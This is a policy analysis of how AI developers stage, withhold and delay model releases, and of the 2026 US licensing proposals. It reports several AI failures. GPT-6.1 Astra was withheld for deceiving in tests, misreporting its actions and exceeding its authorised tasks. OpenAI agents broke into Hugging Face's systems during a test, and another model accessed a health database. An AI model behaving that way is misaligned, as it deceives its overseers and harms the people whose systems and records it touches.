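OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI kept the base model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

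OpenAI scrapped the release shortly before its annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched a new model the same day. This is fairly good evidence that a developer will stop a model at the first step even when rivals are releasing theirs. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also points out that OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only seven weeks later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

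### Whether a stage has kept a model out of a sector

Being in a sensitive sector was often a reason for early access. Google lists health care providers, governments and telecommunications services among the defenders that Fairwind prioritizes. The bank JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Glasswing. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the June expansion included NATO.

These organisations got the models for computer security. Fairwind partners may give the cyber model only to their internal security teams, and must track each employee's use. During Argon's thirteen restricted days, a hospital with access could have used Argon to search its software for flaws, but its doctors could not have used it to summarise their notes. Doctors could try the model once Google opened it to everyone, subject to Google's terms, and until then they still had the older Gemini models. The restricted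 stage briefly kept an improvement from them, as it did from people in every other sector, and had little effect on the spread of AI in hospitals.

Anthropic's treatment of biology and chemistry came closest to restricting a sector. Fable 5 passed most requests on these subjects to the older Opus 4.8, so medical researchers had to do part of their work with a weaker model. Anthropic's reason was the danger of biological weapons. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein programs at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy laboratories use such shells to deliver treatments, but the ability to predict their assembly could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

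After Fable 5 returned in July, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions. HLTH (2026), which covers the health industry, reported that selected biology researchers had access to Mythos 5, and by November life scientists could apply for the restricted functions. The block depended on the subject of a request, so hospitals could still use Fable 5 for other work. An administrator could use it to plan staff rotas, for example, while a researcher in the same building who asked about a virus got an answer from the older model.

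The evidence developers collect at each stage is also of limited use to a hospital. It shows how often a model resists a jailbreak or attacks a system it should leave alone, but not how often it omits a medicine from a discharge summary. A developer could in principle stage a release by sector, starting with ten hospitals and adding others after comparing the model's output with patients' outcomes. The developer would need the hospitals to share those outcomes. It would also need to know which customers were hospitals, and it often doesn't know this when a cloud company or an integrator makes the sale.

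GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have mattered in any sector. In a hospital, for example, an agent that changes a patient's record without permission and then misreports what it did could cause serious harm. By shelving the model, OpenAI kept that risk away from hospitals and its other customers without having to assess the risk to hospitals separately.

### Objections, and how developers have answered them

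Early users gain an advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already among the most powerful firms in computing. Developers reply that this "head start" is intentional, because defenders need time to repair systems before attackers have similar tools. The reply is convincing where a partner maintains software that many people use. Google said that early testers of Argon found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Any hospital using that software can benefit by installing the repair, even if it never had access to Argon.

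The argument is less convincing for an organisation that maintains its own software but is not in an early-access programme. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which helps some smaller organisations. Google offers its repair tool to any cloud customer, but with publicly available models instead of the restricted one.

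A second complaint is that the developer chooses who gets early access. OpenAI declined to name Astra's alpha testers, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose them for their importance to public safety or their value as customers. Developers have partly answered this by publishing criteria. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's group of about 40 organisations with OpenAI's tiers, in which users unlock stronger functions by passing stricter identity checks. Anthropic later introduced verification programmes too. An open application process makes it harder to exclude someone arbitrarily, but the developer still decides each application.

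A developer that chooses its first users carefully may still fail to keep others out. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to what VKTR called Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of launch.

The developer's own staff also use a model before anyone else does, and for more than testing. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. At least until its researchers gained access through a verification programme, a pharmaceutical company limited to the public version could reasonably object that Anthropic had kept the better tool for itself.

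Models can also do harm in internal use, before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rai also mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database. Restricting which customers got access could not have prevented either event.

Developers have responded by applying some of the ladder's controls to themselves. OpenAI now requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused certain training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited its employees' use of a new model when it postponed the public release in November. Anthropic has also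 given "employee-like access" to its models to outside evaluators such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

Such evaluators can make it harder for a developer to overlook or hide a problem. The developer still decides whether to stop, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that new legislation could let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted.

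## Rivals, revenue and open models: how long one developer's refusal lasts

When a developer refuses to serve a hospital group or an army, the customer can go to another developer, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. This is called substitution. The usual argument against one developer refusing on its own is that the customer gets the capability anyway, while the developer loses both the sale and its influence over how the model is used. But the rival's model may not be as good yet, and switching takes time. A refusal therefore normally delays the customer's access to the capability, and the length of the delay can be roughly estimated.

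### Estimating the delay

Let *L* be the number of months until another supplier matches the capability that the developer withholds. Let *S* be the number of months the customer then needs to switch, which includes the contract, security checks, new connections to its records and staff training. The customer will take the quickest route, so the delay is

*D* = min (*L* + *S*), taken over all suppliers willing to serve the customer.

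Suppose a hospital group needs six months to move to another hosted model, because it has to negotiate a price and privacy terms, but only three months to install an open-weight model on servers it already owns. Suppose also that a closed rival's model is as capable as the refusing developer's, and that open-weight models are four months behind. Only the four-month lag comes from measurements.

| Who is willing to serve the hospital group | *L* (months) | *S* (months) | Delay (months) |
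|---|---|---|---|
| A closed rival | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Only open-weight developers, 4 months behind | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Only open-weight developers, 12 months behind | 12 | 3 | 15 |

In this example, a long delay requires every closed rival to join the developer's refusal and the open-weight models to be held back too. Persuading the closed rivals alone would add only one month, because the hospital group could switch to an open-weight model almost as quickly. Holding back the open-weight models alone would add no delay if one closed rival was still willing, because the group could switch to that rival in six months.

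*L* also depends on the task. A hospital that wants summaries of its notes can probably manage with a year-old model, so an open-weight model may already be good enough, in which case the refusal lasts only the three months it takes to install one. A team looking for unknown flaws in a web browser may need the best model available.

The formula leaves out several things. A customer can prepare while it waits, so if the hospital group sets up its servers during the four months, the delay falls from seven months towards four. The substitute may also be worse in ways that *L* does not capture, such as making more errors with medicines or lacking technical support. Secrecy makes any estimate less reliable, since an army need not announce which model it runs or when it changed. A rival may also refuse, or it may take the business, as other developers did during the dispute between Anthropic and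 the Pentagon.

No developer seems to have a true monopoly, which would let it keep up a refusal for as long as it wished because no other supplier would ever catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) estimated that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months.

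### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the institute found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by the institute had put the gap at three months and 7 points. The scores are uncertain by several points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

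*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put open-weight models' lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, compared with six to 10 for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

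More recent results are at the upper end of that range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These measurements support a value of *L* between about four and seven months, but none covers hospital or military staff work. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. General indexes may also make open-weight models look closer than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests.

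Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models, and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.AI's advertised price. A refused customer may save money by switching, and so have a reason to keep the substitute even if the developer later lifts its refusal.

### Distillation and the November computing rule

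Developers that are behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, because this is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

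Distillation may work less well for skills that the stronger model's developer withholds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its US counterpart, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer distilling from them may have few good answers to copy. If so, withholding a skill also slows its spread to open-weight models, and *L* is longer than the general index implies. But Kimi K3 helped with attacks when the testers asked, so the closed models' safeguards do not spread with the skill.

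OpenAI and Anthropic now try to detect and block distillation, and Reuters' unnamed sources said that these efforts have slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, partly because of these countermeasures. Moonshot found it harder to get training data from the two companies' models and began distilling from Google's and Meta's instead, much as a customer refused by one developer goes to a rival.

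The US government added a further obstacle on 19 November 2026 with a Commerce Department rule that requires licences for giving Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in data centres outside the United States. Earlier export controls covered shipments of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The new rule applies above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and operators already providing such access have 90 days to obtain licences. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies.

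A rough calculation indicates how tight the threshold is. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they would take about seven months to do the same. The newest models are probably larger and would take longer.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Another source said that Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts are from anonymous sources and were made within weeks of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.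 Delays at two companies would also not be enough to produce the 12-month lag in the table, because a customer needs only one good open-weight model and the rule does not stop an American developer such as Meta from publishing one.

### A model of the race

Small leads over rivals affect how cautious a developer is, as well as how long its refusals last. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this effect, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being safer slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where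 *e* is the enmity between teams.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, they choose a safety level of μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that is above 1. With μ and *e* both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and four teams choose one quarter, which gives a 75 per cent chance. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own corner-cutting leads to disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams, while the gain from being slightly faster stays the same.

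If every team knows every other team's skill, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The average lead is one third with two teams and one fifth with four, so with *e* at 1 the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 and 80 per cent respectively. In this example, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are.

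The percentages depend on invented values and are not forecasts. The model also has a single prize, whereas developers sell to many sectors over many years and several can prosper at once. A failure in one hospital would hurt patients and the developer's reputation without ending the competition. Refusing a customer also differs from training an AI system carefully, because it reduces revenue and slows the developer's technical work only later, if at all, by leaving less money for the next system. The model does support the narrower conclusion that a developer with many close rivals has less room to be cautious than one with a long lead.

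It also leaves out customers and employees who prefer a safer developer. Amodei relies on them for what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place could set an example too.

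### What developers gave up in 2026

Anthropic's rules changed in a way that fits the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

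The substitution formula offers a defence of the change. If a rival has equally capable AI and is willing to sell it, a pause delays customers only by the time they need to switch, and the more cautious company loses influence. But a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because competitive pressure is greatest then. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

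OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week training pause after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said this suspension had "a real competitive cost" and argued that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether its rivals are applying the same standards.

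Amodei's own essay, published a few hours earlier, described two delays, which Johnson treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for misuse. Separately, it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, so the postponement affects a product that customers would not have seen for some time.

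Anthropic used the pause to better protect model weights from theft and to work on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

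Six weeks is short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail. The delay is also small relative to Anthropic's recent gain in speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, cites an estimate by METR that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a year with six idle weeks would still bring the progress of 92 weeks at the old speed.

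### Revenue and the share listing

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading on 19 November. The listing raised about $81 billion, the largest sum on record. Scripps News reported that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Shareholders who pay such a price expect fast growth. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, cites listing documents showing that Anthropic owes more than $100 billion for computing and data centres. These obligations give it a strong reason to sell to every sector that will pay.

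The pretraining delay did little to reduce current sales, because customers could go on buying the released models. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. The delay is likely to reduce sales later, if a rival has a newer model to sell in the months when Anthropic's would have been ready.

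Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. But the rise is poor evidence that they approved of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them.

Anthropic probably lost more from the earlier delay to Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's statement that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delay and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September suggest that developers will accept some commercial loss for safety. In each case, however, the developer had other models to sell, so these delays do not show that a developer would give up its main source of income or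 turn away a large sector such as health care.

### Whether the delays serve the public or the companies

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the pretraining delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another answered that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

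Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October provides some better evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches, a blog, found that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a list of risks to investors. Because a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. It objects that the company presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards, while it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

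Other critics accept that the danger is real but do not trust the companies to decide how to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with the warning but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down together, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it.

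According to OhmyNews, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of obvious "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to keep competitors out. He said the company's lobbyists wanted new safety rules to apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. He argued that this would burden small companies, including those that merely adapt an open-weight model.

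Epoch AI's estimates support part of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the threshold would cover models far from the frontier. But several leading open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ and would fall below it. A start-up that adapted one of these would probably escape the rules, although one that adapted a newer and larger model might not.

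A developer can sincerely fear its technology and still profit from a general slowdown, so its motives are hard to establish, and they do not settle whether a delay is useful. It is easier to check whether the developer loses anything by delaying and whether outsiders can confirm what it did. The 2026 delays meet the first test fairly well but the second poorly, because in each case the developer set the terms and decided when to resume.

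### Agreements between competitors

If one developer's restraint won't last because its rivals carry on, the obvious remedy is for them to hold back together. OpenAI proposes that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a developer show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants legislation instead, because he thinks voluntary measures will not bind every company.

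OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and has promised to publish its own figures. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. Publishing the figures could also make companies less cautious, as happens in the race model when teams can see how close their rivals are. Publication would therefore help only if it came with an agreement that companies obeyed. Perplexity also does not measure a company's safeguards.

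Competition law is a further obstacle. A company may delay its own product, and rivals can usually share safety research. But if rivals agree on how long to withhold new products, they limit what buyers can get while continuing to sell their older ones. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban.

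A safety argument does not necessarily make an agreement between AI developers to delay deployment lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. European law is more open to arguments about public benefit. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. AI developers would have to show that a joint delay would bring comparable benefits and that a less restrictive agreement would not.

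Some in the industry have asked for an exemption from US competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. An exemption limited to safety tests and incident reports would carry less risk for buyers than one covering release dates, because the companies would still compete to sell their models. It would also do less to prolong a refusal. Even an agreement on release dates would add only one month to the hospital group's wait in the earlier example, unless the open-weight developers, several of them in China, also signed it.

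## Licensing: making release depend on a government's approval

Rival developers may break competition law if they agree to hold back their models, but a government can order all of them to hold back. The strictest way is licensing, which forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until an authority approves it. New drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors need such approval in most countries. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability.

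As of December 2026, no American law, federal or state, made the release of a model depend on government approval. The main bills in Congress would give the government the narrower power to block a model it finds dangerous. China comes closer to licensing, but only for services open to the public.

### The parts of a licensing regime

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three US agencies that could serve as models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through human trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts this approach to the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training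 run and again before deployment.

The law first has to define who needs a licence. Many proposals use the computing power spent on training, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it against records of chip use. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a skill that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ will no longer cover it.

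A regulator could instead test directly for dangerous capabilities, but it can only do so once the model exists, and weak testers may miss some of those capabilities. Thresholds based on revenue or spending exempt universities and start-ups, whose models may be just as dangerous. A regulator can also require a licence for a particular use, such as diagnosing patients, whatever the size of the model.

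The applicant then has to show that the model is safe enough. It might submit test results, an analysis of who could misuse the model and how, and evidence that the weights would be hard to steal. Government scientists can judge this material, or the law can leave the technical work to private inspectors and the final decision to an official or a court.

A licence differs from a power to block in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose developers present 20 models. Tests show that 14 are safe and one is dangerous, but are inconclusive about the other five, one of which is also dangerous. An authority that approves only models shown to be safe holds back six, four of them harmless. An authority that may block only models shown to be dangerous stops one, and the second dangerous model reaches the public. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error. The case for putting the burden on the developer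 is stronger when the possible harm is worse.

Time limits on reviews matter more for AI than for drugs. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so if every American release waited ten months, foreign open-weight models could overtake the ones under review. Developers also replace their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

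Refused applicants need a way to appeal. Approved applicants usually have continuing duties, such as reporting accidents and seeking new approval before a major change, and the authority can suspend a licence if new evidence turns up. The authority also needs penalties large enough to deter violations. The highest civil fine in the main House bill is $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's annualised revenue in July was $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for a single violation would be less than 6 per cent of its daily revenue. The threat of prison for executives would probably be a stronger deterrent.

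### Licensing the developer, the model or the use

A licence for the developer works much like a banking licence. The authority checks the company's security, staff and procedures. The company may then release models without seeking approval for each one, and could sell them to both hospitals and armies.

If a government licenses models, it must decide on each one separately, and each approval or refusal applies to every sector. The authority could attach conditions, such as a ban on using the model for diagnosis, but the developer would have to enforce the ban and often cannot see which sector a customer works in.

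A licence for a use applies to a product with a stated purpose, as when a regulator approves a medical device. This is the most direct way to keep a model out of one sector while it stays on sale in others. But it depends on what the supplier says the product is for, so a doctor can still ask a general chatbot a diagnostic question even if no one has approved it for medicine.

### The case for prior approval

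Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, base their argument on three features of the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model. Developers do not know how to make a deployed model reliably safe. Abilities also spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or copies a model. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators know what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. The enforcement options it considers include licensing and giving a supervisor the power to punish breaches afterwards.

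Prior approval has the clearest advantage where a mistake can't be undone, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually regulated after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the FAA in response to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that people might not get a second chance with an AI system more capable than humans. This argument is much weaker for ordinary failures. If a model leaves medicines out of discharge summaries, a hospital can discover the problem, correct it and warn others.

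Licensing also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because every developer in the country would have to meet the same standard. Each would also have a commercial reason to produce the evidence the regulator wants. The law would not bind foreign developers unless it also covered models that customers import, and it would be very difficult to enforce against people who download them.

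### Objections and replies

The most basic difficulty is that there is no agreed test of whether a general-purpose model is safe. In a drug trial, researchers give a known dose to patients with a known disease and compare the results with a control group's. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this method transfers easily to AI. The product is hard to define because a model behaves differently when given new instructions or tools. Experts cannot list all the harms, let alone estimate their probabilities, and responsibility is divided among developers, integrators and users.

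Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules first while testing methods improve. A licence could also start by covering only the few dangers that testers already measure, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. That would make the regime workable sooner, but approval would not show whether a model is fit for a hospital.

Governments also lack people who can judge the evidence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether public agencies have the technical and institutional capacity to run a licensing system. Developers can pay experts far more than a ministry can. Governments could build up public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or use private inspectors, as the House bill would. But the developer would choose and hire its own inspector, and the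 inspector might hesitate to give a bad report for fear of losing a client. The bill tries to limit this risk with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report by Congress's audit office on the inspectors' independence.

Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may not fit the harm it is meant to prevent, and that reforming laws unrelated to AI sometimes works better. For example, if doctors approve a model's recommendations without reading them, licensing the developer will do little, but changing the rules on medical negligence might do more.

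Established companies may capture the regulator. They can afford the lawyers and tests, they employ most of the experts, and they can press for standards that suit their own methods. The usual response is to exempt small developers. The House bill's strictest duties apply only to companies that have revenues above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so they fall on incumbents rather than new entrants. Such exemptions spare small developers the cost of complying but don't reduce the incumbents' influence over the rules.

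Open-weight developers object instead that they cannot comply with a licence that requires the holder to monitor its model and withdraw it when necessary, so the public would lose the benefits of models that anyone can inspect and run privately. Supporters of licensing reply that publishing a model's weights is the decision that most needs a check beforehand. A high computing threshold would ease the conflict for now. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, took only about a seventeenth of the computing at which the House bill starts to apply. But a model that escapes the rules because it took little computing to train may still have dangerous capabilities.

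### Free speech and the limits of agency power

In the United States, requiring a licence to release software may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops someone from publishing before any harm has occurred.

The closest case concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his program, Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that the source code, which programmers read and discuss, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999 but limited its decision to source code. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher note that it is not binding precedent.

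Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which instruct a machine and can't be read by a person as an argument. Opponents of regulation can answer that a language model's whole function is expressive. Mark and Scher accept that courts will probably protect text that people produce with a model, either as an extension of the user's speech or because listeners have a right to receive it.

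Even so, Scher and Mark expect an approval system to survive, because courts tolerate an administrative restraint that has enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court listed such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to bear the burden of proof, any ban before a court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to rule promptly. A licence that makes the developer prove safety fits the first requirement poorly if weights or outputs count as speech. A temporary order that the government must justify fits all three better. Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher and Mark's optimism about restrictions deserves some caution, because no court has yet tested their view and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has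 long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

Administrative law may be the larger obstacle. Under the "major questions" doctrine, a US agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. An agency therefore probably could not create a licensing system under an existing statute. Even under a new statute, it would have to publish draft rules and consider comments, which can take longer than developing the next model.

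### The American proposals of 2026

The three main federal proposals are a draft by Senate negotiators, a draft by Anthropic, and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) introduced in July. For the Act, the table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). For the two drafts, which are unpublished, it relies on press accounts, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

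| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities | The most powerful models |
| Ground for blocking | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The government judges the model unsafe; extent of the power undecided | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
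| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The government | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not reported | Not reported |
| Challenge | Fast hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | Federal court | The case is before a judge from the start |
| Outside inspection | Licensed private inspectors for the largest developers | In dispute | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
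| State laws | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides certain state laws |

Under all three, a developer could release a model without asking permission, and the government would have to act to stop the release. The licence in the FRONTIER Act is for the inspectors.

An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A final order would require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Without renewal, the provisional and final orders together could keep a model off the market for at most 135 days. PolicyRisk lists penalties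 of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for wilful violations.

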